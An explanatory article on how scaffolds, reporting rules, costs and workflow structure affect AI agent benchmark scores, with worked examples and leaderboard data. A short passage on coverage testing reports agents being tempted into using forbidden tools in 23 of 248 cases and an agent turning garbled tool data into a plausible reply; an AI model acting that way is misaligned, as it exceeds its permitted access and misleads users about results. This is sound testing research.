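# Structure-aware evaluation and reporting of agent systems

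## What goes into an agent's benchmark score

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions and reading the results, often over dozens of rounds. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so other software has to give it the task, run the commands it outputs, show it the results and end the session. That software is the scaffold, which many authors call a harness. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H the scaffold, and divide H into six jobs: observation, context, the control loop, actions, stored state and verification.

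Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a test for success. A separate program, the evaluation harness, hands out the tasks, runs the agent and grades the results. One attempt at one task is a rollout. The number that usually reaches a leaderboard is the success rate, the share of tasks solved, and it tends to appear next to the name of a model. But as the engineers behind Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* point out, anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating a model and a scaffold together. (Anthropic makes the Claude models.)

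### One repair task, from prompt to grade

SWE-bench Verified is a good benchmark for seeing what the scaffold does, because several groups have published how they run it. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or request on the code-hosting site GitHub) that a human programmer has since resolved. The agent gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. In django-11099, one of the smaller tasks, the web framework Django's username check accepted names that ended with a line break. The human fix changed the end of a search pattern from `$` to `\Z` in two places.

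Anthropic has published the log of a typical run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old, on a task of this kind. The model looked through the repository, then wrote and ran a short script that reproduced the bug. It edited the source code and ran the script again. After 12 steps it submitted its fix, which passed the benchmark's tests.

The model chose all of those moves itself. Anthropic had deliberately kept the scaffold minimal, with a prompt that only suggested an approach, but the scaffold still made many of the decisions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists the scaffold's decisions as context construction, tool invocation, parsing, retries, summarization and stopping. Checking also belongs on that list.

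The scaffold supplies the model's context, which is the prompt and everything the model sees afterwards. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the prompt used in the group's own runs of that benchmark. The prompt gives the issue, the repository, the tools and a cap on the number of tokens (word fragments) the model may read or write. It also instructs the model to leave the tests alone, since a sensible renaming could otherwise make a correct fix fail. *The minimal AI software engineering agent* explains that mini-swe-agent, a very small scaffold, adds each step to a growing history and sends the whole history with every model call. Other scaffolds summarize old steps, and the model then works from what the summary kept of those steps.

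An agent's score also depends on its tools. Anthropic gave Claude a command line and a file editor. Epoch provides a command line and two editing tools, while mini-swe-agent provides only a command line. The model chooses which tool to call and what input to give it, but it can only use the tools provided.

The scaffold then has to find the requested action in the model's reply, and there is more than one way to do this. EvalScope's *SWE-bench Verified Mini Agentic*, a version of the benchmark for an evaluation toolkit, has one setting for structured tool calls and another for commands written in plain text.

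When a model's reply can't be parsed or a command hangs, a scaffold could end the rollout and count a failure. Mini-swe-agent instead adds the error message to the conversation and continues the loop, as *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) explains. Anthropic's file editor also gives the model a second chance. It replaces a piece of text only if that text occurs exactly once in the file, and otherwise returns an error. In the Django task, the faulty pattern occurs twice in the same file, so an edit that quoted only that line would fail, and the model would have to quote more of the surrounding code. The model has to work out how to recover, but the scaffold determines that it gets an error message rather than a silent wrong edit.

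Claude checked its work by writing its own test script, which the scaffold did not require. A different scaffold might run the project's existing tests before accepting a fix, or have a second model review it.

Finally, the score depends on when a run stops. Anthropic let Claude continue until it submitted or exceeded its context window of 200,000 tokens. Some runs took more than 100 turns, and others ran out of context before Claude submitted. Epoch allows 2 million tokens of uncached input and output, including reasoning, plus 20 million tokens of cached input (repeated text that the model's provider has stored). A model that exceeds either limit has to submit whatever it has.

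How a run ends can greatly affect the score. nilenso's *Reference Tables* cover 1,460 rollouts on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, with two models each attempting 730 tasks once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 submitted cleanly on 643 tasks, submitted with a recorded error such as a timeout on 75, and never submitted on 12. For GPT-5 the counts were 438, 185 and 107. Over all 730 tasks, the success rates are 43.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36.3% for GPT-5. Excluding the rollouts that produced no submission raises the rates to 44.4% and 42.5%, which narrows the gap from about seven points to two. The reporting rule is the procedure that turns recorded rollouts into a published score, and its treatment of failed runs is easy to overlook.

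After the agent submits its solution, the evaluation harness tests it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task has two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other set checks that the fix broke nothing else, so it passes on the old code and should still pass afterward. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

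These tests make mistakes in both directions. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so many correct fixes fail. OpenAI picked these tasks because a model struggled with them, so the share in the whole benchmark should be lower, but the audited flaws alone affect about 82 of the 500 tasks. In the other direction, the evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review agents' fixes. The result is in the title: METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change.)

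### Template, realized graph and trace

A workflow is the arrangement of model calls, tool calls, checks and hand-offs that a system uses to do a task. The word can refer to a design, to the part of the design that ran, or to what happened during the run. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 77 works on workflow design, gives these three meanings separate names. It represents a workflow as a graph whose nodes are steps, such as a model call or a test run, and whose edges show which step depends on which. The topology is the pattern of which nodes pass information to which others.

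The workflow template is the reusable design, fixed before any task arrives. It is a tuple (V, E, Φ, Σ, A), where V is the set of nodes, E is the set of edges, Φ is the settings of each node (prompts, models, tools), Σ is the rule that schedules the nodes, and A is the set of changes the system may make to the structure. The realized graph is the structure the system uses for one task. The trace records the run as a sequence of entries (s, a, o, c), which give the state, the action, the resulting observation and the cost at each step.

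A small repair workflow might have a file finder, an editor, a test runner and a reviewer that runs only if the fix touches more than one file. The template is the description of this workflow, including its prompts and the rule about the reviewer. The Django fix touches one file, so the reviewer does not run and the realized graph has three nodes. The trace might show a search that found the right file, an edit that failed because the pattern occurs twice, a second edit that worked, and the test results, with the tokens used for each. A second rollout of the same task could easily have the same realized graph but a different trace.

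In the survey's terms, the workflow in this example is static because the designer wrote in advance the branch that determines whether the reviewer runs. A workflow with a rule such as "if the search fails, retry once" is static for the same reason. mini-swe-agent is also static, because its structure is always one model, one command line and one loop, even though the model has great freedom in what to type.

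A dynamic workflow settles part of its structure once it has seen the task. Yue and colleagues distinguish three degrees of this:

- Select: the system switches parts of a fixed larger graph on or off. Adaptive Graph Pruning, for example, starts with every agent connected to every other and removes agents and links to suit the task.
- Generate: the system builds a new graph for each task before running it. Assemble Your Crew does this by adding roles and connections one at a time.
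- Edit: the system changes the graph during the run. AgentConductor draws up a topology, runs it, and redraws it in light of errors and cost until it succeeds or the budget runs out.

A static workflow's published template describes nearly all of its structure. But a dynamic workflow's template may be little more than a list of parts and a rule for combining them, in which case the success rate is an average over many different workflows.

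### Three readings of one score

Zhang and colleagues observe that people read the same benchmark score as a fact about the model, a fact about the deployed system, or a measure of progress in the field. They think only the second reading is well defined, given how scores are currently reported.

A company choosing a coding agent gets the model and scaffold as a package, so the package's score is the one that matters to it, as long as the benchmark's tasks and limits resemble its own. To compare two packages fairly, an evaluator needs to use the same tasks, grading and spending limits for both. The scaffolds can differ, since they are part of what the company is choosing between.

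An agent's score alone isn't enough to judge its model, because the score also depends on the scaffold. B(M, H) is the score of model M in scaffold H. Each leaderboard entry gives one such value, so if two entries differ in both M and H, readers can't tell which caused the difference in score. For comparing models, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* suggests running every model in the same scaffold. Another solution is a factorial design, which runs several models in several scaffolds and reports how much of the variation in scores comes from the models and how much from the scaffolds.

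Using the same scaffold for every model makes their scores easier to compare, but the resulting ranking applies only to that scaffold. Some scaffolds help some models more than others, an effect called model–scaffold interaction, and this can change the ranking. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet under one of the benchmark's own scaffold settings and came last of three models under another. Each combination of model and scaffold was tested on only 15 tasks, with one trial each, so the example illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends using several scaffolds whenever the model is being evaluated. A shared scaffold may also favor some models. Epoch chose its editing tools partly because they fit the two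 leading companies' coding interfaces, which may well suit those companies' models.

Claims about progress compare scores over time, so the tasks and grading have to stay the same. The scaffold should also stay the same if the claim is that models have improved. For claims about the best that anyone can currently do, Epoch recommends testing leading products such as Claude Code, but then part of the progress may come from the product's scaffold. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits behind its own chart all at once, and scores rose significantly. It re-ran key models and now shows only the new results by default. If it had joined the old and new results into one series, the gains from better test conditions would have looked like improvements in the models.

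### What can pass for a better workflow

Suppose a paper introduces a new workflow and the success rate rises from 60% to 70%. Yue and colleagues argue that the gain may come from a better workflow, more compute, or hidden retries and fallback scaffolds, and that the success rate alone can't be used to tell which. They want authors to publish the workflow, how it varies across tasks, and its cost. The argument rests on logic and doesn't establish how often each of these explains a gain.

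A second difference between two systems that could explain the gap credited to the first is a confound. Several recur in comparisons of agents:

- More compute. Five agents in conversation usually make more model calls than one agent working alone, and might win for that reason whatever their topology.
- Different prompts or tools. Yue and colleagues warn that good prompts can make a poor structure look competitive. Even the connection to the model can matter: the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own programming interface and the standard one.
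- Hidden retries and fallbacks. Take an agent that solves a task 75% of the time. If it gets three independent attempts and any success counts, the figure is 98%. If all three have to succeed, it is 42%.
- Added checkers. A new topology often arrives together with a step that tests the answer and sends failures back. The checker may account for the whole gain, and it might have done as much for the old topology.
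- Different budgets. A tight limit on tokens, steps or money hurts a slow and thorough system more than a quick one. Two token budgets of the same size can also differ in practice, if one counts cached reading and the other doesn't.
- Leaked answers. SWE-bench tasks come from public code, and every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or exact wording for some of them. Given only the identifier django-11099, Gemini 3 Flash recited the username fix, `\Z` included. Locking the scaffold does nothing about this, because the answer is already in the model. A scaffold can open a second leak by letting the agent find the fix online or in the project's later history, which is why Epoch blocks network access and deletes that history.

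## How to measure a workflow's structure, calls and cost

Readers could spot many of these confounds if papers published a few more numbers about each system, starting with how many model calls it makes.

Two invented workflows show how the measures work. Workflow A is a single agent that makes 10 model calls per task, costs $0.20 per task and solves 60% of tasks. Workflow B has a planner that divides up the task, three workers that run in parallel, and an aggregator that combines their results. It makes 32 model calls per task, costs $0.70 per task and solves 69% of tasks.

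### The shape of the graph

Yue and colleagues want papers to report several properties of the workflow graph. Their survey doesn't give formulas, but the usual definitions from graph theory and scheduling work well:

- Node count is |V|, the number of steps. A has one node and B has five.
- Depth is the number of nodes on the longest path from start to finish. B's depth is 3: planner, worker, aggregator.
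- Width is the largest number of nodes that can run at the same time because none of them depends on another. B's width is 3.
- The critical path is the path with the longest total running time, max over paths P of Σ t(v) for v in P, where t(v) is the time node v takes. The workflow can't finish faster than this, however many machines it has.
- Communication volume is Σ m(u, v) over all edges, where m(u, v) is the number of tokens that node u sends to node v.
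- Edit count is the number of changes a system makes to the structure during a run, such as adding a node or redirecting an edge. It is zero for A and B, which are both static.
- Structural variation is the average of 1 − S(Gᵢ, Gⱼ) over pairs of runs, where S is a similarity score between 0 and 1. The runs can repeat the same instruction or use paraphrases of it.

All of these depend on what counts as a node. If every model call is a node, then A has 10 nodes and a depth of 10, while B has 32 nodes and a depth of 12. B is about three times the size of A by this convention and five times by the first. Either convention is fine, as long as a comparison uses the same one for both systems.

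Depth is harder to measure when a graph has a loop, because there is no longest path. *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Gharzeddine and Saab, 2026) studies an extreme case in which an agent can go from any subtask to any other, or repeat the one it just did. A graph with n subtasks then has n² possible transitions, so the paper's largest graphs, with about nine subtasks, have about 81. A single run may use only a few of these. The full graph's depth and width are therefore of little use, and it's better to measure the realized graph, counting each visit to a subtask as a new node. Unused transitions still add to the input of the model that chooses the next subtask, because it reads the conditions for all n options at each step.

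The critical path can be used to estimate how much time a parallel design could save. Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, timed each step of an agent that made its tool calls one after another. They then assigned those times to the nodes of a workflow graph and added up the times along the longest path. The estimated average time per task was between a fifth and a third lower than the sequential time, depending on the test set. Real parallel calls may slow each other down, so the actual saving could be smaller.

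### Calls, tokens, time and dollars

A run's dollar cost is the sum over its model calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price), plus any tool fees. In the example, input tokens cost $2 per million and output tokens cost $10 per million.

A's first call reads 3,000 tokens. Each call writes 500 tokens, and the tool it calls returns another 500. The scaffold sends the whole history every time, so each call reads 1,000 tokens more than the one before. Over 10 calls, the agent reads 75,000 tokens and writes 5,000, which costs $0.15 + $0.05 = $0.20. The last four calls account for more than half of the tokens read. Long runs therefore get expensive, and the number of calls is only a rough guide to cost.

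Each worker in B behaves like A, so the three workers cost $0.60. The planner reads 5,000 tokens and writes a 1,000-token plan, which goes to all three workers. The aggregator reads 30,000 tokens, including a 9,500-token log from each worker, and writes 2,000. The planner and aggregator calls together add $0.10.

| Quantity | Workflow A | Workflow B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes, depth, width | 1, 1, 1 | 5, 3, 3 |
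| Communication volume | 0 tokens | 31,500 tokens |
| Model calls | 10 | 32 |
| Tool calls | 9 | 27 |
| Input tokens | 75,000 | 260,000 |
| Output tokens | 5,000 | 18,000 |
| Latency, at 6 seconds per call | 60 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Cost per task | $0.20 | $0.70 |
| Success rate | 60% | 69% |
| Cost per success | $0.33 | $1.01 |

Latency is the time from the start of a task to its end. B's workers run in parallel, so a user waits for only 12 of its 32 calls. If a paper reported only latency, B would look slightly more expensive than A, even though it costs three and a half times as much.

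### What a success costs

Cost per success is the total spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. If an attempt costs c on average and the success rate is p, this equals c/p. That gives $0.20 / 0.60 = $0.33 for A and $0.70 / 0.69 = $1.01 for B.

A wins easily by this measure, but cost per success can also favor a cheap workflow that rarely succeeds. A workflow that costs $0.01 per task and solves 5% of tasks has a cost per success of $0.20, which is lower than A's, but it is little use to someone who needs most tasks solved.

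For a choice between A and B, the more useful number is the price of each extra success:

(c_B − c_A) / (p_B − p_A) = $0.50 / 0.09 = $5.56

On 100 tasks, B costs $50 more than A and solves nine more, so each additional success costs about 17 times as much as an average success with A.

Whether that's worth paying depends on the value of a solved task. Yue and colleagues define the goal of workflow design as maximizing the expected value of R − λC, where R is the quality of the result, C is its cost, and λ is the weight given to cost. If R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a solved task is worth v dollars, then λ is 1/v. B is the better choice if 0.09v is more than $0.50, which means v must be more than $5.56. A software company might pay that for a bug fix, but few people would pay it to have an agent book a restaurant table.

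The $5.56 is also uncertain because its denominator is a small difference between two noisy numbers. If each workflow attempted a separate random sample of 500 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the nine-point gap would be about 3 to 15 points, so an extra success could cost roughly $3.40 to $16. With 100 tasks each, the interval would include zero, so B might not be better.

### What a second try would buy

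B's extra $0.50 could also pay for more runs of A. A fails on 40% of tasks, so if two runs were independent, both would fail on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of tasks. With a perfect selector, which always picks a correct answer when there is one, two runs of A would solve the other 84% for $0.40. That is 15 points better than B and $0.30 cheaper. B would no longer be on the Pareto frontier, the set of systems for which no other is both cheaper and more accurate.

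Real tries fall short of 84%, partly because some tasks are harder than others. The 60% is an average over tasks, and an agent that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again. If pᵢ is the chance of solving task i on one try, the share of tasks with at least one success in two tries is

1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)² = 0.84 − Var(pᵢ)

Two tries therefore reach the 84% bound only if every task is equally hard. If A always solved 60% of the tasks and never solved the rest, the variance would be 0.24 and a second try would add nothing. If A had a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half, the variance would be 0.09 and two tries would get at least one right answer on 75% of tasks.

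The other problem is picking the right answer. On a benchmark like SWE-bench, the agent can't see the tests used to grade it, so a selector must rely on weaker evidence, such as the project's existing tests or another model's assessment. In the mild case above, both tries succeed on 45% of tasks and exactly one succeeds on 30%. A selector that picks the right answer in 80% of those split cases gives an overall success rate of 45% + 24% = 69%.

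That is also B's success rate, and it costs $0.40 plus the cost of the selector. If the selector costs less than $0.30 a task, a second try matches the success rate of B's planner, workers and aggregator for less money.

### The cost of finding a workflow

The $0.70 covers one run of B but not the search for its design. An automatic search may run many candidate workflows on practice tasks. Yue and colleagues count the candidates, any training, the checking of results and any human labeling as a one-time cost, separate from the cost of each run. If the one-time cost is F, each run costs c and the workflow handles N tasks, the full cost per task is c + F/N. A $500 search would raise B's cost per task from $0.70 to $1.20 over 1,000 tasks, but only to $0.705 over 100,000.

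*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) describes workflows that many requests can share, which spreads the cost of creating and vetting them. But a workflow that covers more requests tends to be less dependable. The extremes are vetted code, which works reliably for a narrow job, and written instructions, which cover far more requests but which the model may not follow the same way every time.

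*RobustFlow* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2025) reports separate compute figures for training a model to write workflows, writing a workflow, and running it. The 8-billion-parameter version of the generator took 473 GPU-hours to train. It then uses 1,434 tokens to write a workflow, and running that workflow takes 6,035 tokens. AFlow, an earlier method that searches for a workflow and needs no training, uses 50,316 tokens to find one and 9,568 to run it.

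AFlow's token use looks high in those numbers because the comparison counts the whole search against each query, even though AFlow designs one workflow for an entire family of tasks. If 100 queries shared the search, it would take about 500 tokens per query, less than RobustFlow uses to write a workflow.

### How the same run can have several costs

Model providers often charge less for cached input than for new text. Nearly all of a call's input in workflow A was already in the previous call, so only 12,000 of A's 75,000 input tokens are new, and the other 63,000 could come from the cache. An evaluator could reasonably report A's input as either 75,000 tokens or 12,000.

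Widely used systems count cached tokens differently. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) compares two such counts for a cached call to an Anthropic model. OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, includes cached tokens in the input count, while Anthropic lists them separately. The input counts differed by a factor of two. With u uncached and k cached tokens, the ratio of the two counts is (u + k)/u, which is two when half the input is cached and more than six in workflow A.

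Whether cached tokens count also affects token budgets. A cap of 50,000 input tokens would stop A at its eighth call if they count, and would never stop it if they don't.

It also changes the dollar figures. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, A costs about $0.09 a task and B about $0.36. The price of an extra success drops from $5.56 to about $3.04, although neither workflow has changed. A paper has to report uncached input, cached input and output tokens separately to make such figures comparable.

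Prices also change. If someone measured A in January and B in July, and the provider cut its prices by 60% in between, B would appear to cost $0.28 a task instead of $0.70, which would hide most of its cost disadvantage. Token counts and the date of the price list let a reader recalculate both costs at the same prices. A reported cost of zero also needs checking. Masters and colleagues list a cost of $0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one benchmark from the coding tool Aider, and $14.41 on its refactoring and polyglot benchmarks. The tasks differ, but the zero probably means nobody recorded the cost.

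Latency is easy to distort because evaluators usually run many tasks at once. If 50 copies of A run side by side, 100 tasks take two minutes. Dividing the total time by the number of tasks gives 1.2 seconds per task, but every user would still wait a minute. Parallel runs can also make latency look too long, since the calls may have to queue. Queueing slows B more than A. If its workers had to take turns, B would need 192 seconds rather than 72 and would lose its speed advantage over a serial design. Latency also depends on where the tests run. Masters and colleagues note a systematic timing difference on SWE-bench Verified between Docker, which runs the test environments in local containers, and the cloud service Modal.

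### Comparing a graph with a reference

None of these measures shows whether a graph is a good plan for its task. One way to grade a plan is to compare it with a reference workflow, as Qiao and colleagues do in their benchmark, WorFBench. The model gets a task and a list of possible actions, and has to produce a graph of subtasks.

The grading program first pairs up the steps in the two graphs. It turns each step's description into a vector, ignores pairs with a similarity below 0.6, and finds the best one-to-one matching among the rest. It then computes two scores:

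- The chain score measures whether the steps are in a valid order. The program finds the longest run of matched steps, not necessarily adjacent, that appear in the same order in both workflows. Its length is l.
- The graph score measures whether the dependencies are right. The program finds the largest set of matched steps that have exactly the same links among themselves in both graphs. The size of this set is k.

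For each score, the program divides l or k by the number of predicted steps to get precision (P), and by the number of reference steps to get recall (R). The score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose B is the reference, and a model proposes the same five steps but runs the three workers one after another. The order is valid, so the chain score is 1. But the proposed graph adds links between workers and omits several of B's links. The largest set of steps whose links are the same in both graphs has two members, so the graph score is 2/5 = 0.4. The proposed plan might still produce the same answers as B, but more slowly.

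Qiao and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,146 tasks. GPT-4 averaged 67.32 out of 100 on chains and 52.47 on graphs, and every model did much worse on graphs. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The gap may be partly an artifact of the scoring, because a usable plan can lose most of its graph score, as the serial version of B does. But the researchers also found many real errors in GPT-4's low-scoring plans, including vague subtasks and wrong dependencies.

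A workflow can help a stronger model than the one that wrote it. Qiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write workflows, then gave these to GPT-4 as guidance. GPT-4's score rose from 28.36 to 47.01 on unfamiliar household tasks in the simulator ALFWorld, but only from 55.62 to 56.49 on the shopping benchmark WebShop.

Xu and colleagues use a similar comparison, but to test whether a system produces the same workflow when someone rephrases the request. They took 1,255 instructions and made five variants of each by paraphrasing, adding requirements or scrambling some of the words. They then compared each variant's workflow with the one for the original instruction.

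Their chain score is essentially WorFBench's, but their graph score is less strict. It compares the pairs of steps in which one can reach the other along any path, so a direct link in one graph can match a longer route in the other. B has seven such pairs. The serial version has ten, including all seven of B's, so its precision is 0.7, its recall 1 and its score 0.82. WorFBench's method gave the same two graphs a score of 0.4, so a similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing its formula.

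Xu and colleagues found that systems could generate different workflows from the same instructions, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. The average similarity between workflows was 0.60 for AFlow and 0.81 for ScoreFlow, which writes a new workflow for each query. With paraphrased instructions, the scores fell to 0.49 and 0.73. RobustFlow, which Xu and colleagues trained to give the same workflow for every version of a request, scored 0.97 on unchanged instructions and 0.88 on paraphrases.

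A consistent workflow isn't necessarily a good one. A system that gave the same useless plan for every request would score a perfect 1. AFlow scored higher, at 0.65, when the researchers scrambled most of the words in the instructions than when they left them unchanged. They think it was falling back on a generic workflow. In a test on short Python problems, the training method with the highest success rate (86.8%) had similarity scores of only about 0.5, while the full RobustFlow method had similarity scores above 0.8 and solved 81.9%. Some variation may also be appropriate, such as when a request adds a limit on resources or another requirement that could justify changing the plan.

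### When different graphs do the same job

Different graphs can be equivalent, which complicates both kinds of comparison. Yue and colleagues warn that benchmarks will score identical workflows inconsistently unless they have rules for putting graphs into a standard form. WorFBench partly addresses this by accepting up to 20 valid orderings of the reference steps, and RobustFlow by accepting indirect paths. But neither method can recognize an equally good workflow that divides up the task in a completely different way.

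The problem also comes up with traces. Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools*, look for sequences of tool calls that agents often repeat, to bundle each one into a single tool. To find these sequences, they need to know when two traces are equivalent. An agent that deletes two calendar events ends up with the same calendar whichever it deletes first. Tools that only read data can usually run in any order too. But an agent can't send an email before looking up the address.

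Abuzakuk and colleagues rely mainly on experts to write these rules for each application, because the rules depend on what each tool returns and what else it changes. Even with incomplete rules, they found that at least 14.3% of tasks on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, had followed an equivalent path by the fifth step. Bundling the repeated sequences, some of which a strict comparison of traces would have missed, cut model calls by up to 11.9% across their two benchmarks.

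### Finding the step that failed

Another approach is to grade the steps of an actual run, which doesn't require a single correct graph. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) turns each trace into a graph and has GPT-4o rate every step from 1 to 5. The criteria depend on the type of step. For a tool choice, GPT-4o judges whether the tool was the right one, and for a final summary, whether it is faithful to the results. When a step gets a low rating, the program attributes the failure to an earlier step that fed into it if that step also got a low rating. Otherwise, it marks the step itself as the root cause.

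In workflow B, one worker might invent a figure that the aggregator then copies into the answer. This would count as one failure in the success rate. AgentEval would ideally trace the error to the worker, so that developers don't try to fix it by rewriting the aggregator's prompt.

The researchers tested AgentEval on 150 traces from customer service, data analysis and document processing. Human experts had marked 195 of the 987 steps as failures. AgentEval found 89% of those steps, compared with 41% for a check of the final output alone. That comparison is a little unfair, since checking the final output can only reveal an early mistake if it spoils the result. A better baseline, which uses the same judge and questions on every step but ignores the links between steps, found 67%. The links helped even more with root causes, which AgentEval identified correctly 72% of the time and the baseline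 38%. Two human experts agreed with each other on the root cause 81% of the time.

About 12% of the traces contained retry loops or branches that didn't fit a simple graph. AgentEval unrolls each loop into a series of attempts, and its detection rate on these traces was still 82%. On SWE-bench traces, it found 78% of failing steps but only 52% of root causes. The main results come from one organization with mostly sequential workflows, so they may not apply to large teams of agents.

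Guo and colleagues can also compare a trace with the graph the workflow's designers expected. Runs that departed from the expected graph failed 2.1 times as often as those that followed it. But a departure isn't always a mistake, since an agent may need to change course when a tool returns something unexpected. Automatically failing every such run would penalize some sensible recoveries.

### Checking which parts have run

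A benchmark can also leave parts of a workflow untested. If B's planner never uses the third worker during the benchmark, the success rate doesn't measure whether that worker functions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, adapt an idea from software testing to find such gaps. They list every agent, every tool each agent may use, every tool it must not use, and every possible hand-off of work between agents. Coverage is the share of items in each category that at least one test exercises. B has six hand-offs, two of which involve the unused worker, so its hand-off coverage is 4/6, or 67%.

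The researchers applied this to ten workflows built with OpenAI's software for agents. A model wrote test requests designed to trigger each item, with up to five attempts per item. The tests exercised 45 of the 65 permitted tool connections (69%) and 31 of the 41 hand-offs (76%). These figures come from the paper's detailed results, but its abstract reports 54 of 75 tool connections and 36 of 48 hand-offs. Most misses involved agents several hand-offs away from the start, or specialists with overlapping roles.

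They also tried to tempt agents into using forbidden tools, and succeeded in 23 of 248 cases. Ordinary benchmark tasks might not have revealed these violations, because an agent can complete a task correctly with a forbidden tool. Each test ran only once, so the counts could change on a second run.

High coverage doesn't mean the workflow gives good answers. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh made a customer-service tool return garbled data, the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible reply. Those runs still passed, because the test only required the agent to call the tool, avoid crashing and give a reply without the raw error message.

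## What public leaderboards show about scaffolds and cost

Most leaderboards publish too little data to calculate even cost per success. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) looked at six prominent leaderboards and evaluation frameworks and found only one that fully compared costs. The paper's own leaderboard (HAL) gives the cost of every run and tests many models in more than one scaffold.

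HAL's first results, from October 2025, cover 21,730 rollouts by nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000 to produce. The benchmarks test coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. Developers enter an agent by wrapping it in one function that takes a task and returns an answer. HAL's evaluation harness runs hundreds of tasks in parallel, logs every model call and adds up the tokens and dollars. Before HAL, even comparing models was hard, because only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

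All nine models are now old. Their scores are out of date, but the data can still show how much a score depends on the scaffold.

### Who is on the Pareto frontier

HAL plots accuracy against cost for each benchmark and marks the Pareto frontier. Its definition is slightly stricter than the usual one. A user can split tasks randomly between two systems, so HAL also excludes any system that such a mixture would beat. On HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, for example, one run scored 11.1% for $4.21. No other run is both cheaper and more accurate, but a mixture of two others would score about 11.2% at the same cost.

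The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, for seven benchmarks. It cost $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for Claude Opus 4.1, which was on the frontier for one of eight benchmarks.

Prices explain part of this pattern. When Kapoor and colleagues redrew the frontiers using tokens instead of dollars, Opus 4.1 was on three of the eight. Prices can also change a lot. OpenAI's o3, for example, became 80% cheaper after its release.

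A higher reasoning setting gave the same or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Most of these were single runs, so chance could have changed some of the results in either direction. However, token use and accuracy rose together across runs on six of the nine benchmarks.

### A ninefold cost gap, taken apart

HAL's best-known scaffold comparison comes from Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, such as finding used cars made before 2015 and sorting them by price. GPT-5 scored 42.3% for $171 with SeeAct, a scaffold that works from screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use, which automates a web browser, scored 40.0% for $1,577, solving seven fewer tasks at nine times the cost.

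Those two systems differ in both model and scaffold, but HAL's other runs show that most of the ninefold cost gap comes from the scaffold. According to HAL's *SeeAct* page, Sonnet 4 cost $246 in that scaffold. Switching from GPT-5 to Sonnet 4 within SeeAct therefore multiplied the cost by 1.4, and moving Sonnet 4 to Browser-Use multiplied it by another 6.4.

With a few more runs from HAL's *Online Mind2Web* page, the results also show model–scaffold interaction:

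| Model | In SeeAct | In Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.0%, $259 | 29.0%, $372 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7%, $246 | 40.0%, $1,577 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7%, $5 | 29.0%, $9 |

Sonnet 4 beats o3 by 11 points in Browser-Use but trails it by two in SeeAct. The two-point gap is only seven tasks and could easily be luck, but o3's ten-point difference between scaffolds is probably real. Kapoor and colleagues saw the same pattern more generally, with Claude models doing better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models in SeeAct.

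Agents have since become much better at this benchmark. Steel's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists several systems with scores of 90% to 97%.

### Specialist and general scaffolds

HAL's team also wrote a generalist scaffold, which uses the same tools and prompts on every benchmark and lets the model act by writing Python code. They compared it with scaffolds built for specific benchmarks. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the specialist scaffold CORE-Agent outperformed it in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialist SWE-Agent did so in 11 of 12. The generalist scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

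Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalyzed a later version of HAL's data, covering 18 models, and found that the advantage of specialist scaffolds depends on the benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, the specialist scaffold consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, which tests general assistants, a specialist research scaffold helped some models and hurt others, and HAL's three best results all came from the generalist scaffold.

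They also report that a specialist scaffold can sometimes reach the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. This figure compares the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy with each scaffold, so the two results may come from different models. It also depends on the baseline, HAL's generalist scaffold. HAL's data can't rule out that a specialist scaffold is so closely fitted to its benchmark that it would do worse on similar work elsewhere.

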